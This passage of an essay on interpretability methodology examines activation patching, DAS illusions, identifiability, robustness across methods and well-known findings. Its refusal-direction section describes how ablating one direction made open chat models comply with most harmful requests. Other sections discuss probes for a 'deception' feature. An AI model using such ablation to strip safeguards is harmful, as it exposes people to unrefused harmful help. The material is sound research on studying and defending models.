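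In 28 of the 32 cases, the model then preferred the bridge to the right answer. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. The patch raised the bridge's score as well as lowering the answer's, as one would expect if the neurons carried information about Simba. But part of the effect is just disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question cut the typical margin by 85 to 92 per cent, about half as much as activations from the matching first-step question. Yavuz therefore does not claim that the neurons represent only the bridge.

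A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz measured them all. For *The Lion King*, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

Separate subsets existed mostly when the model was unsure, in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose four neurons each reduce the margin by 1.1. If the margin is 2, any two of them will change the answer, and so will the other two. If the margin is 4, it takes all four. So whether a group looks unique depends partly on how close the model was to a different answer. Yavuz chose the dividing line of 4 after seeing some of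 the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

The study used small models and few questions, and Yavuz calls the results pilot-scale. The experiment used one random group per question, considered only the last token, and selected neurons partly for their individual strength, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their effect on the margin and did not check what text the model would write. The study also did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. It still gives good reason to read "removing these 18 neurons changes the answer" as a report that one sufficient intervention exists, and to ask how many others do.

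### When the rest of the network compensates

The effect of removing a component can also be smaller than the component's normal contribution, because later components compensate. In GPT-2, researchers found backup attention heads that take over when the main ones are removed. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between layers and called it the Hydra effect. Researchers also call such compensation self-repair.

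Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer. A researcher ablates it, and a later head that had added nothing now adds 2. The score falls by only 1, so she concludes that the ablated head is a minor one. She can check by holding all later components at their original activations while she ablates the head, which keeps the later head from compensating. The score then falls by 3, which is what the head contributes in a normal run. The drop of 1 is the effect of deleting it. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs to know the smaller number, because the larger one overstates what deleting the head would achieve.

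### A direction that works by another route

Patching can go wrong in the opposite way, by producing an effect through a route the network doesn't normally use. Researchers often patch only one direction in activation space. A popular method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses training to adjust the direction until patching it changes the model's output as a hypothesis predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the danger with a network of three neurons that copies its input *x* to its output. The neurons' activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

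$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

Only neuron 3 carries the input's effect to the output. Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero.

An input of 1 gives activations (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 changes the activations to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching neuron 3 would give the same output, but this patch left neuron 3 unchanged. The difference along this direction came from neuron 1, and the patch used it to switch on neuron 2. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries the input through the network.

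Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. Given an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to", the model continues with "Mary". To do so, it uses a signal about which of the two names came first. The researchers used DAS to look for this signal in an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task. Patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but patching the entire layer increased that preference by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. But a direction found in the same way in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect in a similar test, and other experiments supported it.

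The developers of DAS disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the removal test to neuron 3 of the toy network, the genuine route. Removing the unread part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along what remains brings the output to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject the genuine route as well.

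This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because it doesn't rescale the shortened direction to length 1, as patching normally would. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction can affect the toy network's single output. We therefore can't use the toy network to judge the test. GPT-2's layer has hundreds of outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there.

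Two other points from Wu and colleagues are stronger. First, the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer made the model predict the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share the task, so a single one that shifts nearly half of the preference is significant. Second, Wu and colleagues argue that whether a direction is "genuine" or "illusory" depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's activations could make the illusory direction look like the genuine one, but they answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of the effect as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure.

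Much of this dispute is about the difference between what a network does and what someone can make it do. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose measuring this difference by comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. The whole patch involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed there. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of a patch's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole patch. If a whole patch moves the output by 4 and one direction moves it by 12, the rest must move it by −8. The direction's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the concept better. By the same reasoning, the rest of GPT-2's MLP layer must have offset the learned direction's effect by about 55 percentage points.

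DAS usually trains on an objective that rewards ever larger effects, so it tends to find directions whose effects the rest of the state counteracts. On movie reviews, the direction it found in the last state of a small Qwen model moved the output three times as far as swapping the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that training targeted the effect of the whole patch, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect is weak evidence for a direction if the training would have produced a large effect anyway. Tanyel and Ayvaz don't claim to settle whether such effects are illusions, and inside the network their comparison can miss an effect that needs three or more regions of the text together.

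### Moving a computation to another prompt

If a component carries an instruction such as "add", copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tried this with attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

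Sums with clock times in a Qwen model looked like a promising case. Ablating five attention heads damaged performance on these sums about four times as much as on any other type of prompt, and probes could decode task information from the heads. Restoring the leading head's original activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Most researchers would have assigned that head a role on this evidence.

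Quirke then moved its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt. The patch had therefore carried over something general about the source prompt rather than anything specific to addition. No head or group of heads in Quirke's main comparison transferred a computation cleanly.

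A failed transfer is informative only if the test can succeed, so Quirke tried it on cases that should work. Transferring a state already known to carry a task raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open. It never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, which was the condition the heads were tested under. In a small network trained for the purpose, an override worked in only one of three training runs. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that the models lack a portable "add" state. Such a state could be in the MLPs or spread across many heads, and the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku did transfer content between prompts, so some internal states can pass a test of this kind.

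### When several explanations pass every test

Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction doesn't reveal which assumption is false. A successful prediction is also ambiguous, because several explanations may predict the same result. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

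The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either. The network was small enough for the researchers to list every possible circuit and test it.

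They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose activations behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps when swapped between inputs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and they could be mapped onto neurons in 159 ways in total.

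The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. One circuit may be another circuit plus a connection it doesn't need, and a network can contain two algorithms at once, in which case both explanations are partly right. Even so, different algorithms for the same network passed tests that researchers treat as strict. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

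Méloux and colleagues take seriously the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. For many purposes this is right. An engineer who wants to correct a model's arithmetic can use any explanation that leads to a working correction. The reply is weaker when a developer wants to know how a model will behave in untested situations, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different behaviour there.

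### Simplicity, training history and wider tests

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They ask why a researcher should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. Research on modular addition also shows that training doesn't necessarily find the simplest method.

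Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so 7 + 8 = 3 on a clock with 12 hours. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this on a clock with 113 hours. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240 degrees. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3. Detailed tests supported this simple explanation.

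Later that year, Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks sometimes use another method, which they called the Pizza algorithm. The network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. For 7 and 8, this lies in the direction of half past seven, or 225 degrees, and doubling the angle gives 450 degrees again. But for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the halfway point is the centre of the dial and has no direction, so the network has to rely on other dials on which the numbers are arranged differently. Researchers can tell the Pizza from the Clock because, on a single dial, only the Pizza's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Someone who simply preferred the more natural explanation would have been wrong about some of these networks.

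Researchers then disagreed about how networks perform a harder task, combining two reorderings of five objects into one. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices, which extends the Clock to this task. Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on the same task and reported a different algorithm, in which neurons sort the reorderings into classes, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place. Both teams supported their accounts with interventions. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues described further structure that partly unified the two accounts. As a stricter test, they used their explanation to prove a lower limit on a network's accuracy without trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, whereas the two earlier explanations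 gave no useful guarantee.

This history suggests that wider and stricter tests can rule out some competing explanations. But that took three teams more than a year, even for networks with one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely. The best explanation still left more than half of the networks without a strong guarantee.

Training a network on several tasks at once can also reduce the number of valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues found this with logical tasks, though the number fell only up to about four tasks. Language models learn far more tasks, which may leave less room for spare circuits, but they are also far larger, and nobody has counted the explanations that would fit one. Copies of a model saved during training can also help researchers choose between explanations. If one of two candidate circuits forms just as the model acquires an ability and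 the other forms much later, the earlier one better explains how the ability arose, though the model may since have come to rely on the later one.

### Stating the assumptions

Readers need to know the assumptions on which identifiability depends. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (May 2026) checked ten papers in the field, including *Towards Monosemanticity* and the paper by Makelov and colleagues. None had a section that set out the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Five used a measure, such as the size of an ablation's effect, to support a causal claim without explaining the assumptions needed to infer the claim from the measure. Three more did so in part. The other two kept the measure and the assumptions separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

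Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and a single person coded them, so the counts can't be generalized to the whole field. They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had a section on assumptions, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, and an abstract would rarely show whether the paper has such a section. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions at all.

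Lin and Liu's proposal is more persuasive than their counts. They want authors to state whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions it needs, test at least one of them and explain what would follow if it were false. For activation patching, one assumption would be that the patch doesn't activate a pathway the network normally doesn't use. Lin and Liu concede that such lists could become boilerplate. But if someone had reported the 12 neurons from the capital questions as a circuit and had to write "we assume that zero is a neutral value for these neurons", a reader could have asked for the neurons' usual values and learned that they were about 2.5.

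## Judging whether two methods are independent

A researcher who can't prove an assumption behind one method can try another method that doesn't need it. If both give the same result, their agreement seems unlikely to be an accident. This is a good argument as long as the two methods wouldn't go wrong for the same reason, but scientists have sometimes taken years to discover that their methods shared a source of error.

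### Dots in the same places

In *Microscopes*, a later chapter of *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking illustrates the argument with his own first experience of laboratory work. Under an electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dots known as dense bodies. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope produced them. The laboratory put slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them under the electron microscope. It then stained the most striking specimens with a fluorescent dye and photographed them under a fluorescence microscope. The letters showed which part of the grid was in each picture, and the dots were in exactly the same places in both sets of pictures. After five minutes with the pictures, Skaer was convinced that the electron microscope had not produced the dots.

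One microscope forms its picture from electrons that pass through the specimen, the other from light that the dye gives off. Hacking calls these "essentially unrelated chunks of physics" and thinks it would be a preposterous coincidence if both created the same arrangement of dots. The detail of the agreement matters. Five dots in a square with room for 100 can be arranged in about 75 million ways. If two interpretability methods both indicate that a model "represents deception", they agree only on a yes or no. Their agreement would be more impressive if they picked out the same 12 replies from 200.

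Hacking also argues from how the grid is made. The manufacturer draws a large grid in ink, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result. Almost any kind of microscope then shows the letters that were in the drawing. Because people made the grid with those letters, they know the microscopes show it accurately. This is calibration on a known case, like planting features in artificial activations. It has the same limit, because a method that is accurate on the known case may not be accurate on a different one, such as a platelet.

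Hacking concluded only that the dense bodies were in the cell, which didn't require knowing what they were. He expected biochemists, not microscopists, to find out what they did, and he called the argument an excellent reason for belief but not a conclusive one. Similarly, agreement between two methods can support a claim that some structure is present in a network without showing that it represents deception.

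### Twelve models with the same mistakes

The philosopher William Wimsatt used the word "robust" for results that stay the same across several methods that are at least partly independent. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, reprint the 1981 paper in which he analysed the idea. If each of *m* methods has a probability *p* of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that they all mislead us is

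$$p^m$$

With *p* = 0.1, three independent methods all fail only once in a thousand times. In an argument made of successive steps, however, each added step makes failure more likely. Suppose a finding from a sparse autoencoder requires suitable prompts, the right layer, a good dictionary and a correct label, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being in order. The chance that all four are in order is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, which leaves a 34 per cent chance that the analysis goes wrong. If a second analysis has four separate, equally reliable steps, the chance that both go wrong is 12 per cent. If the two analyses use the same prompts, that chance rises to 17 per cent.

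Wimsatt warned that robustness can be an illusion, and gave an example from biology. In group selection, some groups survive or reproduce better than others, and this affects how a species evolves. Biologists, including both supporters and sceptics, built twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that it would rarely matter. But when Michael Wade tested group selection on flour beetles, it was often strong enough to overwhelm opposing selection among individuals.

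Wade re-examined the models and found five common assumptions, all unrealistic and all unfavourable to group selection. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. Every model made at least three of the five assumptions, and five models made them all. The models' agreement had looked convincing because most of their other assumptions differed. Wimsatt blamed the shared assumptions on a habit of thinking about groups as mere collections of individuals. Biologists who held different opinions and worked in different teams had shared this habit.

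### The mesosome

Skaer's two microscopes examined material from the same slices, so their agreement couldn't have revealed a fault introduced by slicing or mounting. Bacteriologists encountered this kind of fault on a much larger scale. In the 1950s, electron microscopists began to see bag-shaped membranes, which became known as mesosomes, inside certain bacteria. Woutera van Iterson thought they supplied bacteria with energy, as mitochondria do in plant and animal cells. Antoinette Ryter proposed that they attached a bacterium's DNA to its membrane and divided in two to pull the copies of the DNA apart.

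To see inside a bacterium, microscopists preserved it with chemicals, usually osmium tetroxide, and then cut it into very thin sections. Around 1967, Nanne Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, tried freezing the bacteria and breaking them open in a vacuum instead, and found no mesosomes. When Nanninga treated bacteria with osmium tetroxide before freezing them, the mesosomes appeared. This showed that the new technique could reveal mesosomes, so their absence from untreated cells wasn't just a limitation of the technique.

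Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls that conference audiences responded with disbelief and sometimes "outspoken hostility", and admits to softening the last sentence of a 1971 paper as a result. Theory contributed to the resistance, because mesosomes fitted well with a well-known model in which DNA is attached to the membrane. According to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a colleague's recollections, van Iterson saw pictures of DNA threads reaching towards the membrane as confirmation of that model. Microbiologists eventually accepted that mesosomes were artifacts.

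Philosophers disagree about what to conclude about robustness from this episode. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, describes Nicolas Rasmussen's argument against it from a year earlier. Rasmussen argued that for 15 years microscopists had interpreted pictures of bacteria prepared by a variety of techniques as evidence for mesosomes, so the techniques had agreed on a false conclusion. He also thought that microscopists judged techniques by whether they gave the expected result, as Collins had said of the physicists who searched for gravitational waves. Culp replied that Rasmussen had read too little of the research. In her view, a fuller reading shows that the more robust body of data eventually counted against mesosomes, and that microscopists were right to use robustness to reject them.

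Culp better explains how the mesosome debate ended, since Nanninga's comparison is the sort of evidence that ought to settle it. But Rasmussen's point is still a problem for anyone who has to judge before such a debate ends. A careful reader in 1965 could have counted several techniques in favour of mesosomes and none against, and could not have learned from that count that the sample preparation was at fault.

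Even an artifact can carry information. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* reports that structures resembling mesosomes were frequent in bacteria treated with a toxin and inconspicuous in untreated ones. Chemical preservation may create the structures, but the difference between the two groups suggests that the toxin altered the bacteria's membranes. Similarly, a latent that matches nothing a network uses could become more active after retraining because something in the network had changed.

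### What counts as independent?

Hacking counts two methods as independent when they rely on different physical processes. This standard works well for microscopes but is almost useless for interpretability, because an autoencoder, a probe and a lens all do arithmetic on the same recorded numbers. They differ in their assumptions, so one could call two methods independent if no single false assumption would make both give wrong results.

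As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a false assumption can undermine a reading even if the instrument's user has never thought about it, so a list of assumptions is useful, although nobody can be sure that it is complete. Hacking might object that scientists can trust an instrument without relying on its theory. Researchers once thought that the field emission microscope showed the shadows of molecules, and they went on trusting its pictures after deciding that it showed diffraction instead. But those pictures also fitted the ring-shaped molecules that chemists had proposed in the nineteenth century, so researchers had a reason to trust them that didn't depend on how the microscope worked.

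Probability offers a more exact standard. It would be wrong to require that one method's result tell us nothing about the other's, since two good thermometers in the same bath should agree. The usual requirement is that the results be independent once we know whether the hypothesis *H* is true. If *A* and *B* are positive results from two methods, then

$$P(A, B \mid H) = P(A \mid H)\,P(B \mid H)$$

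and the same must hold if *H* is false. In other words, if a model has no deception feature and the autoencoder gives a false alarm, a false alarm from the probe should be no more likely than before.

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that some of the best cases in science don't meet this requirement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains suspended in water kept moving. He tried pollen from other plants, in case the unusual size and shape of the first grains caused the motion, and then powdered minerals, in case living matter did. The particles moved every time. After Einstein explained the motion in 1905, the physicist Jean Perrin cited such experiments as evidence that it comes from invisible movements within the liquid.

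Brown's experiments were very similar, and many possible faults could have affected them all. If living matter caused the motion, seeing the motion in one kind of pollen would also have made it more likely in the next, so the results weren't independent conditional on Perrin's hypothesis being false. Yet the experiment with minerals helped the argument because it could rule out living matter as the cause. Schupbach concludes that a new method helps when it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier methods had not. The favoured hypothesis should explain why the new method gives a positive result, and the rival should lead us to expect a negative one.

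This accounts for the mesosome better than the other standards do. Another microscope would have used a different physical process but still shown mesosomes in cells treated with osmium tetroxide. Nanninga's comparison changed only the chemical treatment, which was the rival explanation. However, researchers can only design a test against a rival they have thought of. The account may also fit some kinds of evidence better than others. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines its limits when scientific models, rather than experiments, agree.

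### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a model has an internal feature for deception. Each of two methods gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the feature exists and 0.16 if it doesn't. One positive result raises the probability to 0.56. If the methods are independent given the truth, two positive results raise it to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8^2}{0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.16^2} = \frac{0.128}{0.148} \approx 0.86$$

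Now suppose there is also a 0.1 probability that the methods share a flaw that makes every one of them report a positive, whatever is in the model. The probability of two positives is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.676 if the feature exists and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.16² = 0.123 if it doesn't. The developer should therefore believe in the feature with a probability of only

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.676}{0.2 \times 0.676 + 0.8 \times 0.123} \approx 0.58$$

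More methods with the same possible flaw don't help:

| Positive results, with no negatives | Probability if the methods are independent | Probability with a 0.1 chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.33 |

The probability in the last column starts to fall because each method misses a real feature a fifth of the time. Ten working methods would therefore rarely all give a positive result, while ten flawed ones always would. Two positives and a negative give a probability of 0.60, slightly more than three positives, because the negative rules out the flaw.

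After two positives, there is still a 34 per cent chance that the feature doesn't exist and the flaw is present, but only an 8 per cent chance that it doesn't exist and both methods gave separate false alarms. So the flaw is the rival explanation to rule out, as Schupbach's account recommends. A third positive from a method that can't have the flaw would raise the probability that the feature exists to 0.87. A null test that ruled out the flaw would raise it to 0.86 without a new method. For example, the developer could run both methods on shuffled labels and see whether they still report a positive.

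Real flaws are seldom so absolute, and the figure of 0.1 is a guess that is hard to check, but the result depends heavily on it. If the chance of a shared flaw is 0.01, two positives give 0.82. If it is 0.2, they give 0.45, which is less than a single method with no such flaw would give.

The calculation also removes some of the conflict between Schupbach and those who define independence by probability. If we know only that the feature doesn't exist, the methods are not independent, because a false alarm from one makes a shared flaw more likely, which makes a false alarm from the other more likely too. They become independent once we also know whether the flaw is present. A developer can use Schupbach's question to find the rival explanations that matter, then include each one separately in the calculation.

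### What interpretability methods share

Different names for two methods say little about how much they have in common. These are the things they most often share:

| Shared element | How both methods could be wrong | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from one layer | A peculiarity of that layer, such as a few enormous activations, distorts both results | The layer or the component |
| The assumption that features are linear directions | Both miss a concept that lies along a curve, or find only a part of it | The form of the representation, for example with a nonlinear probe |
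| The text corpus | A name fits only that kind of text | The source of the texts |
| The contrast prompts | Both detect a difference in length or wording | The prompts, with length and wording matched |
| The language model that writes the labels | Both results get the same familiar but wrong name | The labeller, who shouldn't see the earlier labels |
| The research team | The same expectations decide which results look worth keeping | The people, who shouldn't know which result to expect |

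The assumption about linear directions is hard to avoid. Barez and colleagues list the linear representation hypothesis first among the field's core hypotheses, and standard probes, autoencoders and many patching experiments depend on it. A nonlinear probe doesn't depend on it, but may itself compute something that the network doesn't represent, as the Othello network showed.

Some methods share parts that are easy to overlook. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all give their results in the model's vocabulary, so all three can miss a concept that has no word of its own. If a developer looked for such a concept with each lens and found nothing, the three negative results would have the same cause.

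Changing the research team is worthwhile, but Wimsatt's biologists show why it isn't enough to make two methods independent. Interpretability researchers read the same papers and often download the same autoencoders and prompt sets. A second team that uses the first team's prompts can catch a programming error or wishful thinking, but it will repeat any mistake in the prompts.

Changing everything in the table at once is impractical and would not always be informative, and Nanninga learned more by changing one thing. If a second method uses a different layer, corpus and set of prompts, and then disagrees with the first, nobody can tell which change caused the disagreement.

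### Autoencoder and probe

Suppose a developer has 100 deceptive replies and 100 honest ones. She trains a probe on them and searches an autoencoder's dictionary for the latent that best separates the two sets. The probe and the latent both reach 90 per cent accuracy and point in similar directions, so the two methods appear to confirm the same feature.

But suppose 90 of the deceptive replies contain a denial, such as "I did not open the file", and only 10 of the honest ones do. A detector of denials would also be 90 per cent accurate. If the probe and the latent both detect denials, they will agree on almost every reply, and this will look like the detailed agreement that impressed Hacking. He could rule out a common cause because the two microscopes worked so differently, but here the prompts are an obvious common cause.

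The autoencoder learned its dictionary without the labels, so a latent that matches the probe's direction is some evidence that fitting the probe didn't merely create that direction. The evidence is weaker if the developer chose the latent from 100,000 others because it fitted the same labels.

To rule out the possibility that the probe and the latent are only detecting denials, she could write new replies in which half the deceptive ones and half the honest ones contain a denial. A detector of denials would be right only half the time on these. If the probe and the latent stayed near 90 per cent accuracy, she could drop that explanation, and she would have learned more than by testing a third method on the old replies.

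### Probe and patching

A probe and a patch differ more than a probe and an autoencoder do, because the result of a patch depends on how the rest of the network uses the activations. If information about deception were present but unused, the probe would succeed and the patch should fail. A successful patch is therefore good evidence against this possibility.

Researchers often give up part of this advantage by patching along the direction the probe found. If a probe labeled "deception" actually detects denials, the patch will add or remove denials, which may well make the model's replies more or less deceptive. The output then changes as expected even though the label is wrong. Successful edits didn't settle which labels were right for the Othello network either.

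Makelov and colleagues showed that the patch can also succeed by activating a route that the network doesn't normally use. The probe can't detect this error because it isn't applied to the later layers. A developer can reduce both risks by taking the replacement activations from new prompts and by comparing the effect of patching along the probe's direction with the effect of patching the whole layer.

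### Internal reading and training data

Evidence from the training data can be independent in a stronger sense, because researchers can collect it without recording any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such evidence when they traced a Claude model's unexpected Russian answers to half-translated training examples. Even if the model that described the activations had invented the references to Russian, those examples would still be in the training data.

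The two kinds of evidence still shared a hypothesis, because the researchers used the descriptions to decide what to search for. A large enough collection of text contains examples of almost anything, so the developer should decide what would count as a match before she searches, and run the same search for a behaviour that the model doesn't have. If untranslated Russian answers were no more common than untranslated French ones, and the model never switched to French, finding the Russian answers would do much less to explain why the model switches to Russian.

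How researchers connect the data to the behaviour also matters. Barez and colleagues survey several approaches. Some search the training data for passages that match the model's output word for word, without using the model's internals. Others estimate a training example's influence from gradients, which measure how the model's weights would respond to it. These estimates depend on the same network that the internal reading describes, and on approximations that may fail, so they are a less independent check than a text search.

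Even a plain search shows only that the examples exist. Something else might have caused the Russian answers. Researchers can test this by removing or correcting the examples, retraining the model and checking whether it still answers in Russian. Retraining a large model is expensive, but the test doesn't rely on a linear direction, a label or a description of any activation.

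## Which findings have held up across methods

Retraining a language model is so expensive that researchers rarely do it to test a single explanation. The field's best-known findings rest on evidence from cheaper methods, and some have held up much better than others. Most date from before 2025, so other researchers have had time to confirm or revise them.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Vostok 7" and later "Vostok" again, the head makes "7" more likely. Elhage and colleagues explained in 2021 how small two-layer transformers do this. A head in the first layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's list of numbers, so the list for "7" records that it came after "Vostok". At the second "Vostok", a head in the second layer attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "7", to the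 output.

The weights support this account, because multiplying them out shows that the second head attends to matching records and raises the scores of the tokens it attends to. The head also attends as the account predicts on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues added evidence from ablation and training. They followed 34 language models with up to 13 billion weights through training and measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during the short period in which induction heads formed. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the right token gets about 1.5 times as much probability. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, but when the researchers gave each position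 direct information about the previous token, these models formed them and showed the same jump. In small models, ablating induction heads removed much of the advantage.

It is hard to think of one mistake that would produce all of these results. For instance, an ablation can mislead by pushing activations outside their normal range, but that wouldn't put a copying rule in the weights. Apart from work on toy networks, such as those trained on modular addition, this is the closest the field has come to describing a full mechanism.

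Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence for large models was only correlational, so anything else that formed at the same time could have been responsible. Yin and Steinhardt tested the suggestion in 2025 by ablating heads in 12 models on tasks with worked examples in the prompt. Performance depended mainly on a different kind of head, especially in the larger models. The output of these heads represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". In defense of the original suggestion, many of these heads started as induction heads earlier in training. Even so, the finding that has held up is about copying, and it doesn't explain in-context learning in general.

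### The refusal direction

Chat models refuse many harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models with up to 72 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations on harmful instructions, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and selected one of the resulting directions, $\hat r$. They then removed it from the residual stream at every layer and token:

$$x' = x - (\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

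If $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (5, 5), the component along $\hat r$ is 7, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a component of zero along $\hat r$.

After this edit, the smallest Llama 2 chat model complied with 79.9 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests, but with only 22.6 per cent when given its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Scores on most tests of general ability barely changed, so the edit hadn't just broken the models. These results are better evidence than a comparison with a random direction would be. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries on average about 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it would have almost no effect.

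Later work has revised the claim in the paper's title that a single direction mediates refusal. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues searched with gradients instead of averages and found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as cones containing many more. That same year, Zhao and colleagues distinguished a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it treat a harmless request as harmful, whereas pushing it along the refusal direction made it refuse without changing its assessment of harm. In 2026, Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance.

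But Joad and colleagues also found that steering along any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused. The original result therefore holds up as a way to control refusal, but not as a complete description of what a model represents about it. Different edits can produce the same change, as with Yavuz's separate groups of neurons. All four studies look for linear directions, so their agreement isn't evidence that a model represents refusal only in that form.

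### Where a model retrieves a fact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They ran the model normally and saved its activations. Then they added noise to the words "Space Needle", which stopped the model from giving the right answer, and restored the saved activations a few at a time.

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store facts. When they changed the weights of one of these MLPs to insert false facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model gave the new answer even when the question was rephrased.

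The successful edits were weaker confirmation from a second method than they seemed. In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing could predict where edits would work and found that it couldn't. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. Once the choice of edited layer was accounted for, the tracing results explained at most about 3 per cent more of the variation in success. The edit to the Eiffel Tower would probably have worked in several other places, so it was weak evidence for the place that tracing had picked out.

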